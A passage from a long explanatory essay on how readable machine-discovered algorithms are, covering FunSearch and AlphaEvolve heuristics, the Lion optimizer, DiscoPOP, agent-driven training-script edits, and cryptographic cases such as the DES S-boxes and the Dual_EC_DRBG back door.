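Herrmann and Pallez say that they could get no further than this line by reading the code, and that they worked out the rest by experiment. They ran the rule on 50,000 items alongside worst fit, which puts each item in the emptiest used bin that can take it. When both rules reused a bin, they mostly chose the same one. But FunSearch's rule often opened a new bin where worst fit's choice would have left less than about 20 units of free space. In their summary, the rule takes an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses worst fit if some bin would have more than 20 units left, and opens a new bin if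 none would. They acknowledge that the real rule differs noticeably from this summary.

The two FunSearch rules thus turned out to follow roughly the same strategy, which Herrmann and Pallez wrote as a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin in which it would leave at least b.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

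When step 2 leaves several bins to choose from, the rule can use first fit, best fit or worst fit. With first fit, a = 5 and b = 24, it used 0.71% fewer bins than the threshold rule on its own distribution and 2.71% fewer than best fit. With worst fit, a = 1 and b = 21, it beat FunSearch's Weibull rule by 0.12% and best fit by 3.39%. Testing the possible values of a and b took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas a FunSearch run costs an estimated $800 to $1,400.

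The simpler rule also beat the FunSearch rules on other distributions, but that comparison is less fair because Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each distribution. They also concede that knowing some rule could beat best fit may have helped them find theirs. They knew this from FunSearch, which also gave them examples to study.

### Google's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve's best-known heuristic also packs bins. Google's data centres run on Borg, a system that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processor cores are idle, so the remaining cores go to waste. An early version of AlphaEvolve improved the existing rule for choosing a machine, and Novikov and colleagues print the result:

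```
cpu = cores the job needs / cores free on the machine
mem = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only if the job takes the same share of the free cores as of the free memory. They therefore favor machines on which the job will leave cores and memory in balance. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. For a job that needs 2 cores and 4 GB, the scores are:

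| Free on the machine | cpu | mem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 2 cores, 4 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

AlphaEvolve searched for the rule using a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year.

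Novikov and colleagues had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the choice. They preferred the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Since the code was better in both respects, the decision doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

Because the formula is readable, engineers who find a job on an unexpected machine can calculate by hand the scores of that machine and the one they expected, and see which term made the difference. They can tell that the choice doesn't depend on whether memory is measured in megabytes or gigabytes, a test that the threshold rule for bin packing fails. They can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no cores or no memory, so Borg has to rule out such jobs or handle them separately. The two shares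 are named "residuals" in the original code, which suggests what is left over rather than what the job uses, but a reader can tell from the divisions what they measure.

But they can't tell from the code whether the rule is a good one. A machine with exactly 2 cores and 4 GB free would have nothing left over, yet it comes third in the table. A reader who knows best fit might think this is a mistake. Whether it is depends on which jobs arrive next, and the evidence on that comes from the simulator and the data centres. The code also doesn't show why all four terms have equal weight.

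A bad choice here wastes resources but can't put a job on a machine that is too small, because Borg considers only machines with enough room. Novikov and colleagues call these decisions "effectively correct by construction". An exact specification offers similar protection. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says in the company's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that Google built one of the system's circuit designs into its next AI chips although the design was "so counterintuitive". A circuit has to compute a definite function, so engineers can check the design against that function even if they find it counterintuitive.

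### Does searching for programs make discoveries interpretable?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". Their best evidence, from pure mathematics, is a program that builds a cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line (lines wrap round at the edges). The program's set has 512 points, 16 more than the largest known before. The program repeatedly compares coordinates counted from the front with coordinates counted from the back. Noticing this helped the researchers write an explicit construction by hand.

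In a related problem, the researchers were looking for admissible sets, which combine small cap sets into large ones and so give a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. One program treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers checked the set it built and found that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made it feasible to find much larger ones. The first program had raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202.

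*The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) gives a similar example from bin packing. It uses FunSearch to look for lists on which best fit does badly even when the items arrive in random order. It then simplifies a repetitive program to a list with two parameters, which leads to a family of lists that can be analyzed. For any whole number m, the bins have capacity m(m + 1), and there are m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m. Each group fills one bin exactly, so two bins are enough. A bin that mixes the two sizes can't be completely full, so the packing then needs a third bin. When m is large, best fit almost always mixes them, so it can use 1.5 times as many bins as necessary. The best previous proof gave 1.3.

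Herrmann and Pallez reject the claim that the bin-packing heuristics are interpretable. They use a stricter definition, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They argue that nobody could have predicted from the Weibull rule's code that it would beat best fit, and that studying the rule was no different from studying a black box.

The two sides are partly comparing different things. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that they mean easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That is the right comparison for a cap set, where the alternative to the program is a list of 512 points, but the alternative to a packing heuristic is best fit, which takes one sentence to describe. Once a program has built a cap set, a computer can check the set completely, and any pattern in the code is a bonus. But a heuristic has to deal with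 items that haven't arrived yet, so its users need to know which ones it can handle.

### Testing the scope of a heuristic

Someone who has to rely on such a rule can learn a lot about it without fully understanding it. The most direct test is to change one property of the inputs at a time, such as the range of sizes, the length of the list or the units. Changing the units needs no new data and immediately exposes the flaw in the threshold rule.

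Another test is to remove parts of the code and see whether the results change. In the Weibull rule, the term with the cube adds only 0.08 to the score of an empty bin when the item is 50, while some scores differ by 20 or more. Deleting that term should rarely matter. But without the last line, the rule would open a new bin almost every time it couldn't find an exact fit.

Many of the details are probably accidental. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems of this kind for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

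Like Herrmann and Pallez, Pelleriti and colleagues compared evolved programs with a simpler alternative. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, allowing 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later search therefore achieved no more than ordinary tuning could.

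New test data can reverse a result. On one programming-contest problem, ShinkaEvolve's program improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones, while OpenEvolve's gained 1,606.

A tester can also search deliberately for the inputs on which a heuristic does worst. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) gives a language model examples of such inputs, with an explanation of why the heuristic does badly on them. The resulting heuristics did about 28 times better than FunSearch's in the worst case, and better on average too. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) reports that language models' changes to a rule for admitting batches of work to a GPU brought large average gains but made some workloads much slower. Google's 0.7% is also an average, so some kinds of job could now be doing worse than they did under the old rule.

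## Explaining a training algorithm found by search

Counting the bins shows within minutes how well a packing heuristic works. A training algorithm takes far longer to judge because its product is a neural network. The program that adjusts the network's weights may have ten lines, and a reader can work out exactly what it does to any weight in a single step. But a training run may repeat those lines 100,000 times on billions of weights. The goal is a network that recognizes images or predicts text well, and no specification lists the weights that would achieve it. The network's quality also depends on its design and on the data, so the same ten lines can do better than another algorithm in one setting and worse in a different one.

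### The search that found Lion

The best-known example is Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers found by machine search. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) compares it mainly with AdamW, the usual optimizer for large networks. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient squared. The gradient is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, estimated from a batch of examples. At each step, AdamW divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the weight by a small multiple of the result. It also pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay.

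The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. It then repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program. A change could insert a line, delete one or alter part of one, using 45 common mathematical functions. To score a program, the search used it to train a tiny network, which took up to 20 minutes. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only about a tenth of them, because most computed the same thing as an earlier one. The whole search used the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one Google TPU V2 chip. A purely random search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

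The tasks that Google cared about could be 10,000 or more times larger than the test tasks. Programs often kept improving on the tiny networks after they had started getting worse on larger ones. The researchers therefore tried promising programs on tasks 10 times as large as the test tasks. They then tried the programs that beat the baseline there on tasks 100 times as large as the test tasks.

### Simplifying 21 lines

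The winning program has 21 lines, and eight of them can't affect anything it returns. One subtracts a variable from itself, and the last changes the learning rate after the program has finished using it. An automatic tool removed these lines. The rest can be condensed as follows, where g is the gradient, w the weight, lr the learning rate, and m and v two stored numbers:

```
g = arcsin(clip(g, lr))     clip scales the gradients down if they are too large
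m = 0.1 * g + 0.9 * v
v = 1.109 * m - 0.109 * g
step = m / sqrt(m * m) + 0.4602 * w
m = cosh(step)
subtract 0.0002 * lr * step from w
```

People did the rest by hand, with justifications of varying strength:

| Change | Justification |
|---|---|
| delete the line with `cosh` | the next step overwrites m before using it |
| replace `m / sqrt(m * m)` with the sign of m | they are equal unless m is 0, when the division is undefined |
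| delete `clip` and `arcsin` | Chen and colleagues saw no drop in quality without them |
| merge the two averages into one | the result is roughly the same |

A reader can check the first two from the code alone. The third relies on experiments, because clipping does have an effect: it stops a batch with unusually large gradients from dominating the average. For the fourth, we can substitute the formula for m into the one for v:

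$$v_{\text{new}} = 1.109\,(0.1g + 0.9v) - 0.109g \approx 0.002g + 0.998v$$

Chen and colleagues describe this as equivalent to a single average with a factor of about 0.99, which became Lion's default. Rounding 1.109 to 1.1 gives exactly 0.99, but without rounding the factor is about 0.998. An average with a factor of 0.99 mostly reflects the last 100 gradients or so, while one with 0.998 mostly reflects the last 500. The published results come from the simplified version, so the difference doesn't affect them. But the search is not evidence for 0.99, because the program it selected used a different number.

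### One step of Lion

The simplified rule has three lines:

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g$$
$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w)$$
$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The sign function is signum, which Massalin's superoptimizer computed in four instructions. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, one step changes two weights as follows:

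| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| m | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| g | −0.3 | 0.0004 |
| c | 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012 | 0.00009 + 0.00004 = 0.00013 |
| sign(c) | −1 | 1 |
| new w | 0.5 − 0.0001(−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005 | −0.2 − 0.0001(1 − 0.2) = −0.20008 |
| new m | 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168 | 0.000099 + 0.000004 = 0.000103 |

The first gradient is 750 times as large as the second, but the sign term moves both weights by 0.0001. The first column also shows why Lion has two factors, 0.9 and 0.99. The latest gradient is large enough to reverse the direction of this step, but the stored average hardly changes and stays positive, so a small gradient next time would move the weight back down.

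The researchers tested whether both factors are necessary by using a single one for both purposes. A mid-sized image model then reached 79.5% accuracy with 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99, compared with 80.8% for Lion and 80.1% for AdamW. Lion needs the second factor to beat AdamW, which no one could have learned from reading the three lines.

### How good Lion is

Chen and colleagues reported large gains on some tasks and almost none on others. Lion raised the accuracy of the same image model from 75.5% to 77.4% when they trained it without altering the images to add variety. With Lion, an image generator reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Lion also stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two, so it could train the image model on 8 chips instead of 16. But on ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 76.5%. Language models with up to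 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW, but did slightly better on a set of language tasks.

Later tests on language models are less favorable to Lion. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned 11 optimizers separately and found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same settings would have been unfair to one of them. *PowerStep* (2026) also found the two close when Lion had a lower learning rate, as Lion's designers recommend, but Lion became unstable at AdamW's learning rate.

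### A theory that arrived later

Nobody designed Lion to solve a stated problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues, a separate group led by a different Chen, later proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion with weight decay does solve one, minimizing the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The bound follows from the second line of the rule. The sign term moves a weight by at most η, and weight decay first multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, so

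$$|w_{\text{new}}| \le (1 - \eta\lambda)\,|w| + \eta$$

If |w| is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is also at most 1/λ, so the weight can't leave the range. If the weight starts outside the range, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. In the worked example, where λ is 1, a weight that has reached 1 stays there however long the gradients push it upwards, because weight decay exactly cancels the upward update.

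It is harder to prove that Lion lowers the loss inside the range, because momentum (the stored average m) can carry a weight past a low point and make the loss rise for a while. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found a combined quantity that doesn't rise:

$$H = \text{loss} + k \sum_i \left(|m_i| + \lambda\, m_i w_i\right)$$

where k is a positive constant and the sum runs over all weights. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function. Each term in the sum is at least 0 as long as the weights are within the bound, and all of them are 0 when m is 0. H therefore can't keep falling by trading a higher loss for a negative sum. The proof is exact for infinitely small steps, while real steps add an error that depends on the learning rate. It also assumes exact gradients, but *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves that Lion converges with noisy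 gradients as well.

### What the theory predicts

The theory makes predictions that nobody could have made from the original paper's results. One is that the weights should quickly move inside the bound. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained a small image network with λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. Another is that increasing λ should do no harm until the bound excludes the best weights. In their simplest example, the loss $(x - 1.5)^2 + y^2$ is lowest at x = 1.5. Lion reaches the lowest point with λ = 0.5, which sets the bound at 2, but stops at x = 0.67 with λ = 1.5, because that is the bound. The image network's training loss likewise began to rise only when λ passed 0.56.

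We can use the same result to see when the bound matters. For a 7.5-billion-weight language model, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used λ = 0.01, which puts the bound at 100, and a learning rate of 0.0001. They trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), 3 million at a time, which took 100,000 steps. The sign term can move a weight by at most 10 in that many steps, so no weight could have come near the bound. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that in such cases Lion solves the ordinary problem, without a bound. For an image model, the Google researchers used the same learning rate but λ = 10, which puts the bound at 0.1. A weight pushed in the same direction at every step would get 95% of the way there in about 3,000 steps.

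Other researchers have used the theory to change the algorithm and predict the result, which is a good test of whether the theory explains why the algorithm works. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies weight decay only when the optimizer is already moving a weight towards zero. Its proof has the same form as the one for Lion, but lacks the term that enforces the bound. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the argument to Muon, the optimizer with the tuned coefficients, where the bound applies to the singular values of each weight matrix.

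### What it leaves open

The proofs show that Lion solves a bounded problem, but this doesn't establish that it is better than AdamW or explain why the sign function is a good choice. Lizhang Chen and colleagues replaced the sign function with others, each of which gives a different bound. The sign version did best on two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but the order was reversed on ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues suspect that the search favored the sign function because programs were tested on transformers. They also admit that they lack a "physical intuition" for how the algorithm moves and that they found their Lyapunov function partly by guesswork.

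Lion's better image models have more than one possible explanation. The Google researchers thought that the sign function adds noise, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Lion's image model had a higher training loss than AdamW's (0.75 against 0.61) but was more accurate on new images. When the researchers added random noise to the finished weights, Lion's loss rose to only 1.37, while AdamW's rose to 3.74. But a tight bound on the weights could also raise the training loss and improve accuracy on new images. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by lowering λ, which loosens the bound but keeps the sign function. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) offers a third explanation, that taking the sign limits the damage from occasional huge gradients.

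*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that also arrived at sign-based updates, which is some evidence that the sign function wasn't a fluke of one search. However, the optimizer it found kept some of Adam's averages, and the test runs lasted only 500 steps.

### Lines that nobody asked for

Lion's search started from a program that people understood, whereas *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs and built whole learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. The researchers recognized some of the evolved programs as neural networks trained by gradient descent, because people had already invented that technique.

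In later experiments, the researchers started with a working algorithm and changed the task to see what evolution would add. On tasks that required protection against overfitting, programs acquired lines that resemble dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. On tasks that required fast learning, they acquired a gradually falling learning rate. The code doesn't label these lines, so the researchers had to infer their purpose from what the lines computed and which tasks produced them. On tasks with more than two categories, many programs calculated their learning rate from the average of the weights, far more than in control runs, but the researchers didn't know why.

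A language model can give the code it writes sensible names and comments, which make the code easier to read but may not explain its effects. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to propose loss functions for training other models on human preferences. They trained a model with each proposed function and gave the scores to the language model. The best function, DiscoPOP, performed well on tasks that the search hadn't used.

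The training data consists of pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Let ρ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, so that ρ starts at 0. A standard loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$, which always falls as ρ rises. DiscoPOP mixes it with an exponential:

$$(1 - \sigma(\rho))\,\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}) + \sigma(\rho)\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \sigma(\rho) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\rho}}$$

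With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, the two losses are:

| ρ | −10 | −2.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

DiscoPOP's loss has a dip at about −2.4 and a hump at about 1.5. Every pair of answers starts between them, at 0, where reducing the loss moves the model towards the answer people liked less. A pair can get past the hump only if a large step or training on other pairs carries it over. Lu and colleagues noticed this odd shape and suggested that it might introduce examples in a useful order or add helpful randomness, but they didn't establish that either happens. Someone could follow every operation in the formula and still expect training to favor the preferred answer from the start.

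### Agents that edit the training script

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets a language-model agent edit a training program. In the announcement, which Garry's List reposted, Karpathy describes a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut a larger model's training time by 11%.

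At least one edit had a clear reason. According to Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy's Autoresearch GitHub Explained*, the agent exposed a bug that Karpathy had missed for months. Karpathy explained that the attention calculation lacked a scaling factor, which left the model's attention spread too thinly. Anyone who knows how attention works can see why adding the factor would help, and can expect it to help other models that lack it.

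Other edits are harder to assess. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) prints several that an agent using autoresearch accepted. One replaced a standard layer with a simpler version that does less arithmetic, which might allow more training in five minutes. Another gave the model fewer, longer passages of text. A third changed one of AdamW's averaging factors from 0.95 to 0.97. This makes the average longer and steadier, but that doesn't explain why 0.97 would be better, and a single better score could easily be luck.

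We can estimate how much luck to expect. Suppose that none of the 700 edits had any effect and the scores differed only by random noise. The first edit would beat the original program with a probability of 1/2, the second would beat both earlier scores with a probability of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted edits is

$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac{1}{701} \approx 6.1$$

Twenty is well above this, and the gain on the larger model is good evidence that the edits help as a group. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the larger model had twice as many layers. But several of the 20 edits could still be useless. After each real improvement, a useless edit is also more likely to pass by chance, because it then has only one new score to beat.

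*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured this noise by running a version of autoresearch 26 times on a small Apple computer, with several random starting points for each recipe. Scores varied noticeably even when the recipe didn't change. The paper also cites a study that trained one unchanged program 693 times and estimated that checking each edit with a single run would count about one in seven useless edits as improvements. In *PACE* (2026), self-modifying agents that accepted every apparent gain made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of these weren't improvements under a stricter check. With a statistical test, the agents accepted fewer than one change per run.

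*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Its system first measures how much the score varies between random starts. It then repeats the best run with new starts, and credits an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation. Finally, it undoes the agent's edits one at a time. This can show which edits help, but not why they do.

### Unexplained methods that people designed

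Some people object that critics hold machine-found methods to a stricter standard than human ones, and two widely used designs support this objection. One is the gated layer, which Noam Shazeer tested in transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). An ordinary transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a simple function to each resulting number. A gated layer also multiplies the input by a second matrix, then multiplies the two sets of results together, number by number. Shazeer did not explain why this helped and credited "divine benevolence". Many language models now use gated layers.

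The evidence that they work is a set of measurements, which others have repeated. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), the ordinary transformer had a loss of 1.865. Changing only the simple function to GeLU lowered the loss to 1.863, and adding a gate to GeLU lowered it to 1.807 with the same number of weights. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. It proposes that gating makes the training problem better conditioned, so that training progresses more evenly in different directions.

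Batch normalization did come with an explanation when Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015. The method rescales the numbers entering a layer so that they have a fixed average and spread across each batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that this speeds up training because each layer no longer has to adapt to constant shifts in its input. Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalization, which brought the shifts back. The networks still trained about as well as before. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) gives a third explanation, that the method lets training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. Engineers kept using batch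 normalization throughout because its benefits didn't depend on the original explanation.

So the objection is right about explanations. Lion now has a better theory than gated layers do, and nobody refuses to use gated layers because they lack one. But machine-found methods do warrant stricter testing, because the more candidates a search tries, the more likely the winner's score is partly due to luck or quirks of the test. Lion's search tried tens of thousands of programs, while Shazeer compared only a handful of variants, all based on a gating idea that other researchers had already used.

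Researchers collectively also try many ideas and publish the ones that appear to work, so human-designed methods need similar checks. Wen and colleagues list several optimizers, nearly all designed by people, whose inventors claimed to train language models twice as fast as with AdamW. When Wen and colleagues ran their tests, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many of the earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW, and changing its learning rate alone could make it twice as fast.

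## Judging an explanation that comes with the code

Ioffe and Szegedy believed their explanation of batch normalization, and other researchers could test it because it was public. Some designers know why their code works but keep the reason secret, and others make up a reason to hide the real one. A language model will generate an explanation for almost any code on request, whether or not the explanation is correct. Cryptographers have the longest experience with doubtful explanations, because they have to consider that a designer may want to deceive them.

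### The secret criteria behind DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. It scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight tables called S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four. IBM published the whole algorithm, so any programmer could trace it on a given message. But the criteria for choosing the tables stayed secret until 1994, as De Meyer and Vaudenay recount in *DES S-box Generator*.

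The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had worked with IBM on the tables, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. *Extended Analysis of DES S-boxes* reports that a 1982 book by Meyer and Matyas gave part of the reason for the tables' design, which was that they needed as few logic circuits as possible. This made them cheap to build but didn't show that they were secure.

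An attack that Biham and Shamir first published in 1990 and describe in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) settled much of the argument. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that occur too often. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the DES tables resisted this much better than random tables would have. In 1994 Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had known about the attack and had built in safeguards from the beginning. Because of these safeguards, the attack needs more than $10^{15}$ bytes of messages chosen by the attacker. IBM had kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed the attack.

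Anyone can check the tables against the eight criteria that Coppersmith published. One of them is that two inputs that differ in a single bit must give outputs that differ in at least two. Here is the first table's output for 000000 and for the six inputs that are one bit away from it:

| Input | Output | Bits that differ from 1110 |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 1110 | – |
| 000001 | 0000 | 3 |
| 000010 | 0100 | 2 |
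| 000100 | 1101 | 2 |
| 001000 | 0010 | 2 |
| 010000 | 0011 | 3 |
| 100000 | 0100 | 2 |

Suppose a programmer swaps the outputs for 000000 and 000010. The inputs 000000 and 100000 then both give 0100, so the difference between them disappears, and a differential attack exploits this. The changed cipher would still decrypt everything it encrypted, because DES decryption works with any tables. Only someone who knew the criterion, or compared the table with the official one, would notice the damage.

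The criteria mainly protect against one attack, differential cryptanalysis, and in 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack that needs fewer messages. The criteria also don't cover the length of the key. The NSA wanted 48 bits and IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying keys one after another. And although the criteria show what the tables are good for, De Meyer and Vaudenay point out that it is still unknown how IBM generated these tables.

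### A constant that could hide a back door

Programs that encrypt data need random numbers for their secret keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the data. In 2006 the US standards institute, NIST, recommended four methods for generating random numbers. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. A program can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but working back from the product to the number is infeasible. In each round the generator has a secret number r. It multiplies r by Q to get its output, and by P to get its next internal state. In a 2007 talk, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, pointed out that the standard gave Q as a bare constant, with no derivation. They also noted that some number e must satisfy P = eQ. Someone who knows e can calculate

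$$e \times (r \times Q) = r \times P$$

and so turn a piece of output into the generator's next state, which determines everything it will produce from then on. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* puts the output needed at 32 bytes.

Finding e from P and Q is infeasible, but a designer who picks e first and uses it to calculate one point from the other already knows it. The same code with the same constants is therefore safe if nobody knows e, but gives no protection against anyone who does. A reader could follow every line and run every statistical test on the generator without learning whether anyone knew e. Shumow and Ferguson showed that a back door was possible, but did not show that anyone knew e.

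The generator came with an explanation. Project Bullrun collects examples, including slides from a 2004 NIST workshop that claimed generators based on number theory offer "increased assurance". The argument was that predicting the output means solving a hard mathematical problem. This is plausible for an outsider, but the argument doesn't cover a designer who knows e. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, the cryptographer Schneier reported in 2007 that the generator also had a slight bias, which other researchers had described the year before.

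The generator could mix extra input into its state between requests, and in the first version of the standard this blocked the calculation with e. A one-line edit in March 2007 added another multiplication by P at the end of each request, which made the calculation work again as long as the attacker could guess the extra input. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) argues that the added step fails at its apparent purpose, protecting earlier outputs from someone who later captures the state, because mandatory self-tests keep the earlier state in memory. It theorizes that NIST had added the extra input without knowing about the back door, and that the NSA then persuaded NIST to make the edit. *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the generator, describes other proposed changes that would have destroyed the back door but never took effect.

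News reports in 2013 appeared to confirm that the NSA had created the generator with a back door, and NIST withdrew it the following year.

### Fitting a justification to a constant

Cryptographers try to prevent such suspicions with "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, constants that come from a simple public source. The hash function SHA-1, for example, uses the hexadecimal constant 5A827999. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that this is the whole part of $2^{30}\sqrt{2}$. Since nobody chose the digits of √2, it seems that nobody could have chosen the constant.

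*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) shows why this isn't enough. It considers an attacker who wants a standard to include an elliptic curve with a secret weakness. The attacker first looks for a weak curve, then presents a derivation that leads to it. The derivation can start from π, e, √2 or cos 1, use more or fewer digits, use any of several respectable hash functions, and put the steps in a different order. Each choice sounds reasonable by itself, but twenty choices between two options give more than a million possible constants, each with a plausible justification.

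To make the point visible, the researchers produced curves from well-known mathematical constants whose published numbers contain the hexadecimal digits BADA55. A random 224-bit number has 56 hexadecimal digits, so these six digits could start at any of 51 places. The chance that they appear somewhere is

$$\frac{51}{16^6} \approx \frac{1}{329{,}000}$$

That is rare for a single derivation, but an attacker who can try a million should find a few.

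*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives a general formula for the chance that a designer can find a curve with a secret weakness. If a fraction ε of curves has the weakness and the designer can choose from N curves, the chance is $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N$. If one curve in a million is weak and the designer can choose from a million, this is 63%. The reader therefore needs to know how many candidates there were, as with the winner of a large machine search.

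Running a published derivation can show that it is wrong, even if it was offered honestly. The Brainpool curves are a European standard published with a procedure for deriving their constants from π and e. The BADA55 Research Team reran the procedure and found that it doesn't generate the standard's own curves. For one 256-bit curve, the last 24 digits of the constant A are 26DC5C6CE94A4B44F330B5D9, and the constant B begins with the same 24 digits. The researchers blame the procedure's complicated way of selecting inputs. This looks like a mistake rather than sabotage.

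So a derivation is strong evidence only if it leaves few choices open and reproduces the constant exactly. A proof that works for any constant picked at random, like the earlier one for the simple hash function, avoids the problem.

### How accurate model-written explanations are

A language model has no obvious motive to hide a back door in an explanation, but its explanation can still be wrong. One of the earliest evaluations found that 67.2% of explanations by OpenAI's Codex model were correct, according to *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026). Recent models do much better on some tasks. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), four small models explained security flaws, and human graders gave 875 of the 986 explanations (89%) full marks for both correctness and completeness.

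Most security flaws belong to well-known types, though, and a model can explain familiar code correctly by recognizing it. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations depend on what the code does. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, then changed one line so that the program behaved differently and asked again in a new session. The model passed if a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations.

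| Programs | Model | Changes a person could identify |
|---|---|---|
| single functions | GPT-4 | 76.5% |
| single classes | GPT-4 | 33.3% |
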